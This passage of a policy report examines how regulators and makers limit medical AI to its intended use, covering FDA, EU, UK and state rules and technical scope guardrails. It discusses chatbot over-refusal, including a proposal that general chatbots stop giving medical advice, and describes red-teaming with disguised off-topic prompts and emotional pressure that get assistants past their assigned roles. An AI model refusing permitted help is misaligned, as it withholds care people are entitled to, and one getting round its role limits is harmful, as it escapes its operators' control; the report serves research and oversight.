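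One counterargument is that a general-purpose product doesn't become a medical device just because many people use it medically. Otherwise search engines and home medical encyclopaedias would be devices too. Many health questions also concern insurance or exercise, which the FDA leaves alone. But a search engine mostly sends people to pages others wrote for the public, whereas a chatbot composes an answer about the user's own symptoms. The case for treating a chatbot as a device therefore seems strongest when it has health features and connected records, and weak when its maker neither promotes nor designs it for health.

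The FDA hasn't accepted the argument, and in practice it doesn't regulate commercial chatbots. If it accepted the argument, a product with hundreds of millions of users would need authorisation it doesn't have. The agency could soften the effect by postponing enforcement while it asked companies for evidence, as it has done with other software.

### The FDA's risk grid for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The FDA described the paper as neither guidance nor a change of policy, and did not address whether the agency had the legal power to adopt its ideas.

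Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA lists convincing falsehoods and uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks of generative AI devices. Lunit's program takes a chest X-ray and returns ten scores, so its maker can test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. A conversational program accepts anything a user types, and the FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual kind of testing.

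It therefore proposes to judge risk on two scales. One describes how independently the software acts, with four levels that Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists as non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The other describes how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A score for a person's future risk of heart disease is non-directive. Examples from the FDA's paper, collected in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), show how much risk can vary within a level:

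| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Directs someone to act | Recommends hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Tells someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department |
| Acts without supervision | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction about insulin wouldn't make it less of an instruction. The agency would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with advice to act. It is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, since patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. It would count sending people to hospital unnecessarily as a harm, as well as failing to send those who need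 to go. That could matter a great deal to makers of products like ChatGPT Health, which was often too cautious about minor problems in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

The grid describes a chatbot's risk better than the company's statement of what it intends. But the FDA would apply the grid only to devices, and the paper doesn't settle which functions are devices, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If a company's statement of purpose keeps its chatbot outside device law, the grid won't apply even to the advice about chest pain, which is near the top of its risk scale. Covington also notes that the FDA hasn't explained how positions on the grid correspond to its existing device classes or how much evidence each position would require.

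### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA proposes what it calls a competency-based approach to testing generative AI devices, which would resemble the way doctors are assessed. Doctors take exams, work under supervision and face later checks, but nobody examines a new doctor on every patient the doctor might meet.

The first stage is benchmarking, which means running large numbers of standard tests outside patient care. The paper lists ten elements, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses and performing equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy. For the element that directly concerns intended use, testers would try to lead the device outside its scope through trick prompts, emotional pressure or a long conversation that slowly changes subject. A device that refuses too many proper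 requests would also do badly on this element.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, can take five forms. The maker can run the device on stored records of real patients, or run it silently alongside normal care without showing anyone the output. Trained actors can play patients, or clinicians can judge the device's answers in real cases. The most demanding form is a study that follows patients from the start. A low-risk device might need only one of the easier forms. Throughout, the FDA would assess the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

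That last point fits evidence from Britain, where Bean and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's exam scores and how well members of the public did when using it. Most forms of clinical confirmation could still miss this problem. Stored records already contain facts that an untrained patient might leave out, actors know which symptoms matter, and a clinician who judges an answer doesn't have to act on it. For a consumer product, the FDA would do better to require a test with ordinary users who choose what to type.

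Lenz, who advises device companies, thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are new names for tests that makers already run. She also points out that the paper doesn't discuss how a company should set the requirements that determine its pass marks. Those requirements are closely tied to intended use, because a pass mark for "answers health questions" is almost impossible to justify, whereas doctors could at least debate one for "advises adults with asthma when to seek urgent care."

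The agency also asks whether it should tolerate more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products authorised, supports this and says its founder proposed a similar trade to the FDA in 2024. The firm would profit from a quicker route to market, but its argument is somewhat persuasive for off-label use. A study before launch can't include uses that nobody has thought of, and the maker may find them in conversation records within weeks. However, the first users bear the risk, and monitoring catches a wrong all-clear only if somebody later finds out what happened to the patient. Lenz says the FDA has been reluctant to accept such trades in practice, although its guidance for other devices allows them.

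Many device makers build on a model from another company, which may change it without telling them. The FDA suggests that the developers of these underlying models, called foundation models, could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file. It could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and the developer's promises to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file, with permission, in their own applications. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to the file a maker of gelatine capsules gives the FDA so that drug companies can use the capsules without learning the recipe.

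Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product works. The scheme is sensible, but developers may have little reason to join, and the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A company that can offer health advice through its own chatbot without authorisation has even less reason to help others through a review it doesn't face.

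So far, few products of the kind the proposals cover exist. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Innolitics cites an apparent exception, an UpDoc product that the agency cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model to converse with patients but follows a fixed protocol underneath, so the disagreement may be about what counts as generative AI. A fixed protocol is also one way to keep a product's abilities close to its stated purpose.

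### What commenters asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation-model developers, supported the two scales but wanted clear criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Without these, it argued in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), two companies might describe similar products differently, and FDA reviewers would have no common standard for deciding who was right.

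The Chamber also asked the FDA to decide whether each function is legally a device before applying the grid. It opposed treating patient-facing software as riskier just because a patient uses it, reasonably pointing out that information a patient will discuss at a future appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a medicine at once. It preferred testing a device on defined tasks to testing it on general "competency", a word that could make buyers think the software has a doctor's all-round ability.

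The Chamber warned that abrupt category lines would lead makers to design around them instead of reducing risk. That objection also applies to the Chamber's own position. The line between device and non-device is the most abrupt, because whether a product needs any evidence can depend on it. If the FDA first decided whether a product was a device and relied mainly on the maker's statement to do so, companies would have a strong reason to reword the statement.

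The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, called for oversight based on risk. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups wanted developers to answer for how the devices perform. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health, which would largely abandon the maker's stated purpose as the test for oversight.

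Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software able to do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. U.S. states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. An AI system that passes something like a licensing exam and then advises patients doesn't fit clearly under either system. The FDA is unlikely to resolve this soon. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but didn't issue the key guidance until years later.

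### A European hospital gives a chatbot a new job

In the EU, the AI Act also covers a user who changes a system's purpose. Suppose a hospital buys a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters and translate leaflets, neither of which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A year later, the emergency department starts using the chatbot for patient triage, which is on the list, by entering patients' symptoms and letting it decide who sees a doctor first.

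Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, the Act's term for the maker. A hospital that repurposed a chatbot to triage patients would have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, show that it is accurate enough, arrange human oversight, assess whether it complies with the Act and register it in an EU database. The chatbot's original maker would no longer count as the provider of the triage system.

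The original maker would normally have to cooperate, for example by supplying information and technical access. It does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A ban on medical use in the chatbot's terms would therefore benefit the maker even if the hospital ignored it. The hospital would then be responsible for a model it didn't build and might know very little about.

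Article 25 puts responsibility on the organisation that chose the new use, which is fair. But the duties suit a software company better than a 300-bed hospital, and some hospitals might respond by not recording how staff use the chatbot. The wording also leaves it unclear when a purpose has changed. A department that adds the chatbot to its triage procedure has clearly changed the purpose, while a nurse who asks it for a second opinion on two busy nights probably hasn't, though a wrong answer could harm patients in either case.

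Under Article 26, a hospital that buys a system already sold for high-risk use is a deployer, and must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions for use. It must also put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

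Read literally, the European rule would stop a hospital from using certified triage software on children if the instructions say adults only, even if the software had done well in a local test. US law leaves that choice to the doctor. The European rule makes accidental off-label use less likely, because hospital staff must read the instructions and set up the software to match. It also makes it harder to use software off-label for patients whom makers have neglected, even when that use is justified. A hospital with favourable evidence might have to persuade the maker to extend the instructions, or take on the maker's duties itself.

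The duties in Articles 25 and 26 don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices. Until then, the obligations of the hospital in the example come mainly from medical device law, data protection law and its general duty of care to patients. The Medical Device Regulation already makes anyone who changes the purpose of a device on the market responsible as its manufacturer, but that rule fits this case poorly because a general chatbot isn't sold as a device.

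### A note-taking tool and a health coach in Britain

The MHRA, the UK's device regulator, examined two products near the boundary in a workshop on 5 February 2026. The participants came from the agency, the health service, industry, universities and patient groups. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their views, which it says are not MHRA policy.

TORTUS, the first product, transcribes consultations and turns them into clinical notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a class I device, the lowest-risk class. A note of what a doctor said is plainly documentation. If the software also decides which symptoms are relevant, or suggests a condition the doctor didn't mention, it begins to support the diagnosis and would probably need a higher class. Participants couldn't identify exactly when this happens. They also worried that if the notes were accurate,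 doctors would gradually stop checking them, removing the human review that the low-risk classification depends on.

The second product, Nu, is an AI health coach from Numan, a digital health company. Numan treats it as a wellness tool but wants it to explain users' blood test results. Participants thought that interpreting a person's own medical data, or claiming to help manage a disease, could make Nu a medical device. Whether advice counts as medical can also depend on who receives it. Participants thought a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day, which seems like lifestyle advice, might be medical advice for someone taking medication for obesity.

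They also tried to draw the line by wording. In their view, a chatbot that concludes "You have this disease" is probably a device, while "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user. This test is weak because a developer could easily add "may" to every answer, and someone with crushing chest pain would hardly notice. By contrast, under British guidance, as summarised in the same report, an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis when lay people use the software. The FDA followed the same reasoning when it decided to ignore "talk to your doctor".

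The participants were much firmer about disclaimers. They said a sentence such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" is not enough if the product's answers amount to a diagnosis, and that the product's status should depend on its actual function and risks. They recommended technical limits on what a product will do. They also wanted makers to avoid names like "Clinical Companion" for non-clinical tools, since a name can suggest a purpose that contradicts the disclaimer.

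But participants feared that strict limits on regulated products would push people towards unregulated ones. If a regulated product won't answer a question about a blood test, its user can paste the result into a general chatbot that will answer it. The report gives no figures on how many people would switch, but the concern is plausible because general chatbots are often free and already on people's phones.

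The participants proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. This would suit companies that sell specialised health products, two of which took part. It would also take correct advice away from people who can't easily see a doctor, and the MHRA has no obvious power to impose it on products that aren't medical devices. A more modest suggestion was a system for reporting products that people use outside their stated purpose, modelled on how researchers report security flaws. Doctors could act as "smoke detectors", since a patient may not know that a wellness app has begun to diagnose. The regulator would at least learn which boundaries people cross most often.

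Participants also suggested that makers of products just outside device law publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product isn't a device and how they stop it from becoming one. The MHRA couldn't enforce these statements, but critics could check specific claims in them. For example, if a maker says its health coach doesn't interpret blood tests, critics could check whether it does when a user asks.

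### Laws that regulate the use itself

Some laws regulate a particular use instead of a product's stated purpose. Washington State, for example, forbade police to use sketches in facial recognition searches, and several laws of this kind cover therapy chatbots. The FDA instead defines a digital mental health device by whether its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition. An article on the legal site Mondaq points out that consumers may not be able to tell such devices from wellness apps.

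Illinois's 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. The law applies whether or not the FDA considers a product a medical device.

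The maker's description still matters. The Act exempts self-help materials for the public that don't purport to offer therapy, so a company could argue that its "companion" offers only self-help, even if users regularly tell it about their panic attacks. Nevada's law of the same year has a similar gap. It forbids companies to supply AI systems specifically programmed to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it, but a general-purpose chatbot can hold the same conversations without being specifically programmed to.

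Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots applies if the supplier claims that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The second test makes the law better than one based only on the supplier's claims, because a company can't escape it just by changing its terms. The law allows these chatbots but, among other things, requires companies to disclose that users are talking to AI and restricts what companies can do with users' data. A court would still have to decide what a reasonable person would believe about a chatbot that comforts people well but denies being a therapist.

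Utah has also allowed AI to prescribe, within tight limits. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

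On the FDA's grid, this system would eventually act largely on its own, but on decisions with fairly limited consequences. The short list reduces the harm an error can do, because the system can't prescribe a strong oral drug even if it misjudges a patient badly. It can still mistake another skin disease for acne and delay the right treatment.

The staged review also produces evidence, but not much at first. If the doctor found no bad prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual statistical standard. After 500 patients without an error, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would not be for insulin, where one bad dose in 170 could put someone in hospital, so the state would need a much longer first stage. The reviewing doctor also has to notice the errors, which is easier if follow-up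 visits show how the patient's skin responded.

Rules of this kind are precise because each covers only one use, but this also limits them. A legislature can't write a separate law for each of the thousands of things people ask a chatbot, and a pilot for acne provides almost no evidence about eczema.

### Stated purpose or actual use

Regulating by stated purpose works fairly well for narrow tools. A company that makes an X-ray program for adults has a clear claim to prove, and a doctor who uses it on a child can see that the evidence doesn't cover children. If the law held the company responsible for every use it knew about, the company might refuse to sell to hospitals that treat children, even though some of them have nothing better. The American exception for authorised devices avoids this problem. European makers also have to look out for systematic off-label use.

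The same approach works badly for general-purpose models, because a company can deny a medical purpose in one sentence and keep the features that attract medical questions. It doesn't have to make the chatbot any worse at answering them.

Regulating a product by what it can do, rather than by its stated purpose, would cover too much. The same chatbot can comment on an ECG, screen CVs and explain a lease, so it would fall under medical, employment and legal-services rules at once. No company could test it for everything, and regulators would have to grant exceptions for most of what it does.

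How people use a product is a better guide than its stated purpose, if regulators count only common uses that the maker knows or ought to know about. Under this approach, a chatbot that millions of people consult about chest pain would need a clinical study, but one that a few hundred people consult about rare diseases would not. The US regulation on intended use already lets the FDA consider known use of an unauthorised product as evidence, so the agency could partly adopt this approach without a new law. Courts might not accept that evidence on its own, but for the main health chatbots the FDA could also cite how they are promoted and designed.

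A rule based on how people actually use an AI system faces two serious difficulties. First, a company whose liability depends on what it knows has a reason not to look, so the rule would have to require it to count health uses. Counting means analysing people's medical conversations, which needs privacy protection at least as strict as that for other health records. Second, smaller developers, especially those who release models for anyone to download, can't see how people use their models, so the rule would have to apply to whoever runs the service.

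OpenAI already publishes how many people ask ChatGPT about health each week. With a breakdown of those questions by type and urgency, a regulator could see which purposes the company should have to prove ChatGPT works for, whatever its terms of use say.

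## Technical guardrails that limit use to the intended purpose

A scope guardrail is a technical measure that stops or discourages use outside the intended purpose. It works even when users haven't read the intended-use statement. For example, an X-ray program with a built-in age limit can reject a six-year-old's film even if the doctor doesn't know about the limit. But the software first has to detect that the use is off-label, which is easy for some limits and close to impossible for others.

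### Reading the patient's file

The simplest guardrail compares the facts in an image file with the limits on the AI tool's label. Hospitals usually store medical images in a format called DICOM, which keeps details such as the patient's age, the body part and the scanner model with the picture. A program can read these details and reject images of patients under 14, or images from scanners the tool's maker hasn't tested. This check takes little computing power and makes no mistakes if the details are correct. It would also prevent accidental off-label use in hospitals whose network sends every chest film to the same AI tool.

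A check on patient details such as age fails if those details are missing. *AT-CXR* (2025) describes an experimental system that decides which chest X-rays software can assess on its own and which need human review. It accepts both ordinary picture files and DICOM files, but it converts the DICOM files to ordinary pictures and removes private health information. An age check placed after that step would probably have no age to read, so the maker has to put the check before it. Software also can't enforce a limit that its maker never set, and van Leeuwen and colleagues found that only 29 of 139 intended-use statements specified which patients the product was for.

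### Checking the image itself

Out-of-distribution detection estimates from the input alone whether it resembles the data a tool was built on. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, describe a recent method for medical images. It starts with an existing image model that turns each picture into a list of numbers, z, summarising its visual features. In the smaller version the list has 384 numbers. A second program, called an autoencoder, compresses the list to 128 numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. The researchers train the autoencoder only on familiar images, such as adult chest X-rays, so it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones less well. If ẑ is the rebuilt list, the error is

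r = z − ẑ

Some errors are common even for familiar images, and others almost never occur. The method therefore splits r into separate components, e₁, e₂ and so on, and divides the square of each by its usual variance among familiar images, λ:

S = e₁²/λ₁ + e₂²/λ₂ + … + e₃₈₄²/λ₃₈₄

An error of 2 in one component adds only 1 to the score S if that component's usual variance is 4, but 16 if its usual variance is 0.25, because familiar images then rarely produce an error that large. Statisticians call S a squared Mahalanobis distance. *AT-CXR* uses the older and simpler form, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average of the reference images, without an autoencoder.

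The last step is to choose the value of S that triggers a warning. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest the value that 95% of familiar images stay below, so about 5% of ordinary patients will trigger one.

In a test with chest X-rays, the method gave a random child's image a higher warning score than a random adult's 94% of the time. A common alternative, which uses the classifier's low confidence in its answer as the warning sign, did so 72% of the time. A classifier can therefore be confident about a child's X-ray without good reason. However, the adult and child images came from different collections, so the method may have partly detected differences in equipment. It could do worse in a single hospital where the same machine X-rays everyone.

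Even 94% leaves many false alarms if children are rare. Suppose a hospital runs the check on 1,000 chest films, 20 of them children's. At the suggested threshold it would flag about 49 adults, so even if it caught every child, roughly seven in ten warnings would concern adults. Checking the age in the file would identify the same 20 children with no false alarms. The image check is more useful for problems that no field in the file records, such as an unusual artefact.

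Checking for unfamiliar inputs also works best when the difference is obvious. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* reports a combined check that caught all 400 bone X-rays mixed with 400 chest X-rays, with few false alarms. Di Salvo and colleagues tested a subtler difference, treating one broad group of skin lesions as familiar and lesions from pigment-producing cells as unfamiliar. Their method scored 59%, not much better than guessing. With a true positive rate of 95%, its false positive rate averaged 43% across their five tests. The skin test raises that average, so the rate for chest X-rays is probably lower.

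Stricter thresholds don't solve this. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which concerns tissue slides from drug-safety studies, reports that trying to miss even fewer abnormal samples produced more false alarms than pathologists could work with. The researchers still thought checking the alarms took less time than examining every slide by hand.

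A warning that an image is unusual also doesn't mean that the tool will get it wrong. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two chest X-ray classifiers. The researchers altered the classifiers' internal representation of the images while leaving every output practically unchanged. A monitor of the representation raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images themselves, for example by blurring or rotating them, the representation monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%. These monitors compared batches of 200 images, so the figures don't apply directly to a check on one patient. But a doctor who gets frequent warnings about harmless differences will probably learn to ignore them.

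Ideally, the check would predict actual mistakes. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* tried this for a program already in use, with scans from 73 sites in eight countries. To set the check's threshold, a hospital needs examples of the program failing on its own patients. These take a long time to collect because a good program rarely fails, and the hospital may have to start again after an update.

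### Scoring each patient's similarity to the training data

In Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Coleman (2026) proposes to make such a check a regular part of medical practice. Before a doctor uses an imaging tool, separate software would compare the patient's image with the images used to build and test that tool. It would combine four measures into one score:

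- how similar the image is to the training images as a whole
- what percentage of the training images are very similar to it
- how similar it is to the test images as a whole
- how similar it is to the closest single test image

The test images would count more because the maker checked the tool's performance on them. If the score marked the patient as an outlier, the doctor could choose not to use the tool, have its result checked another way, or use it with less confidence.

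The proposal responds to a simpler idea from the philosophers Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu, who suggest withholding a tool from groups for whom it probably works badly. In one of their examples, doctors would not use a breast cancer program on men because it was trained only on women. Coleman objects that a patient's group is a poor guide to how typical a particular image is, since someone from an underrepresented group may have a very typical X-ray and someone from a well-represented group may have a very odd one.

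The Freiburg results partly support him, because Lunit's program gave far fewer false alarms in older children than in younger ones. A similarity score would limit use to cases the evidence supports, which are not always the cases the label allows. It might accept a typical 13-year-old and reject an adult with unusual anatomy, although the certificate covers only the adult.

Nobody has yet tested the idea in practice. Coleman acknowledges that researchers still have to find out how dissimilar an image must be to justify a warning, and that the tool won't necessarily get an outlier wrong. The design may make this harder because, to protect trade secrets, the software would compare general visual features instead of the ones the tool uses. It could then flag differences that don't affect the tool, as in the experiment by Badea and colleagues, and overlook some that do.

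Coleman wants the scheme to be voluntary and thinks makers would join because it would reassure hospitals. Makers would also have an incentive to set the threshold for warnings high, since each warning gives doctors a reason to trust their product less. An outside body could check for this by comparing the tool's error rates in patients with and without a warning.

### A familiar image put to a new task

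None of these checks detects a new task. When a doctor uses stroke triage software to rule out a blocked artery, the patient, the scanner and the image may all be what the maker intended. The same is true when a hospital has nobody on duty to read the scans that the software doesn't flag. The use is off-label because of what someone decides after the software has run, and the software has no information about that decision.

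It is similarly hard to spot when a tool has been moved to a place where the disease is rarer. The share of its alarms that are false rises sharply, but a check that looks at one image at a time will miss the change, because each patient at a general practice may resemble some patient at the hospital where the maker tested the tool. A running count of how many patients the tool flags could reveal the change within weeks.

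Makers can design tools to discourage some untested uses. Stroke software could move suspicious scans up the queue without displaying "no blockage found" for the others, so that a tired doctor has no negative result to rely on. The doctor could still infer one from a scan's place in the queue, but would have to think about it.

### Autopilot on roads it was not designed for

Driving provides the best-documented field test of a scope guardrail, because cars log driving data and public agencies investigate crashes. Tesla's Autopilot can keep a car in its lane and control its speed, but the driver has to supervise constantly. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing its driver, Joshua Brown.

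The crash happened on a divided road with occasional intersections, when a truck turned across the car's path. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but nothing in the car enforced this limit. Its software allowed automated steering there at up to 90 miles an hour (PropertyCasualty360, 2017). The warning addressed a real weakness, since the car's collision-avoidance systems were not designed to detect crossing traffic (Axios, *Tesla's safeguards 'lacking' in self-driving car crash*, 2017).

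In September 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*. The board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended that carmakers prevent such systems from operating on roads they aren't designed for. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said manufacturers should be able to do this with GPS maps, according to KQED. The board also wanted better ways to check that drivers are paying attention. Brown, the driver in the collision, had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37.5 minutes the system was in use.

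The board also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, develop a way to verify that carmakers limit these systems to the conditions they were designed for. A letter from NHTSA (2020) lists this recommendation as one the board had already repeated.

NHTSA later examined hundreds of Autopilot crashes. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that in 211 crashes the front of the car hit something an attentive driver would have had time to react to, in 111 the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automated steering, and in 145 it left the road because of poor grip. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable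 misuse apparently played a part.

By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) lists the recall as "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". Tesla's remedy was a software update that added controls and alerts to encourage drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road, according to the recall report quoted on Advanced Driving Hub. Tesla did not generally block Autopilot on unsuitable roads. By July 2025 the update had reached 2,002,587 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.6%, probably more than a recall requiring a garage visit would reach.

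The update's effectiveness is doubtful. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), whose scope includes use "in environments the system is not designed for". In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA listed 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. NHTSA's engineers also found that, when they covered the camera that watches the driver, the update made no difference to when the warnings began. Carrier Management (2024) reported that part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

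Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show whether the update made driving safer, since the letter doesn't give the distance those cars had driven or the number of crashes to expect without the update. The finding about warnings is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing the same feature before and after the update.

A map-based block would have addressed the Florida crash more directly than an alert, because the car would not have steered itself on that road. Maps can be wrong or out of date, and a block would also remove whatever benefit Autopilot gives drivers who supervise it properly on ordinary roads. But Tesla had already told owners not to use it on such roads, so it can't easily use that benefit to justify leaving the feature on. A jury has since considered a similar crash.

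### Telling a chatbot to stay within its role

A chatbot has to infer from a person's words whether a request falls within its role, whereas a car can look up what kind of road it is on. Companies mainly use three kinds of guardrail to keep chatbots within their role. A system prompt is a set of instructions given to the model before the user's first message, for example to discuss only appointments at one clinic. A topic classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks whether each message or answer is on topic. Refusal training changes the model itself by showing it many examples of requests it should decline. Developers use this mainly for requests that would be harmful in any setting, because they can't know in advance that a particular customer's chatbot should discuss only mortgages.

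Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, tested whether a system prompt could keep a model outside the FDA's definition of a medical device. An earlier version of their study, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, describes the method. They told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to support health professionals without replacing or directing their judgement. The instructions listed specific diagnoses and treatment directives, especially in emergencies, as examples of breaking this rule. The researchers then asked each model about preventive care and five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, stroke and an opioid overdose. They repeated every request five times.

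For preventive care, both models complied in their final answers, though Llama 3 sometimes began to give forbidden advice that a fast reader could have seen before an apology replaced it. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's gave advice that would make the software a device. When the researchers added a plea for help from an inexperienced doctor, the figures were 80% and 36%. In the published study, the researchers also gave the models examples of acceptable answers, but Weissman told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the models still produced device-like advice.

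The models date from May 2024, each percentage is based on only 25 answers, and the FDA has since loosened part of the guidance. The instructions were also hard to follow, because they allowed recommendations about diagnosis and treatment but forbade specific ones. Still, the result shows that writing a legal boundary into a prompt doesn't reliably enforce it.

It is less clear that the models should have followed their instructions. The researchers judged the models' advice clinically appropriate, and some of it was what any bystander should do, such as giving naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. A chatbot that doesn't mention naloxone, to avoid becoming a medical device, would be following its instructions but putting the patient at risk. A better prompt would make an exception for emergencies and specify what the chatbot may advise while help is on the way.

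Topic classifiers have trouble with ordinary questions too. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built one at JPMorgan Chase for a chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. They trained it on 250 real on-topic questions and 250 off-topic ones written by language models. They tested it on 200 real questions, 46 of which were off-topic. It classified 76% of them correctly, but a system that let every question through would have been right on 77%.

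Accuracy is a misleading measure here because most questions are on-topic. The team also reported macro F1, which gives equal weight to the on-topic and off-topic groups. The classifier scored 0.66, while GPT-5.2, a much larger model working from written instructions, scored 0.45. Letting every question through would score about 0.44. The classifier's accuracy and macro F1 together imply that it caught a little under half of the off-topic questions and wrongly blocked about 24 of the 154 on-topic ones. A similar classifier for detecting attempts to manipulate another of the bank's systems was right 95% of the time, perhaps because such attempts are more distinctive than off-topic questions.

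### Twenty-one assistants and their off-topic questions

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models stay within an assigned role. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including ones for bank customers, staff questions about human resources and medical appointments. Each assistant received 50 questions within its role and 3,351 off-topic ones in English, and the same numbers in Chinese and Hindi. The off-topic questions came from a collection of general-subject exam questions. The researchers also used a language model to disguise each one as something the assistant might properly handle, without changing the underlying question.

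The score has to penalise an assistant that answers everything as well as one that refuses everything. The researchers first average the refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions, then take the harmonic mean of that average, R, and the acceptance rate for proper questions, A:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

An assistant that refuses everything has A = 0 and scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. Qwen-3 235B, a large model from Alibaba, accepted 99.05% of proper questions in English. It refused 99.32% of plain off-topic questions but only 28.70% of disguised ones, so R, the average of the two, is 64.01. Its score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01), or 77.77, which looks respectable even though the model answered about seven in ten disguised questions.

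Lei and colleagues also tried adding a short reminder after each user message, telling the model to return to its original instructions. The table gives some of the English results, in per cent except for the score:

| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
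| Llama 3.3 70B with reminder | 98.29 | 98.40 | 85.43 | 94.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 | 79.90 |
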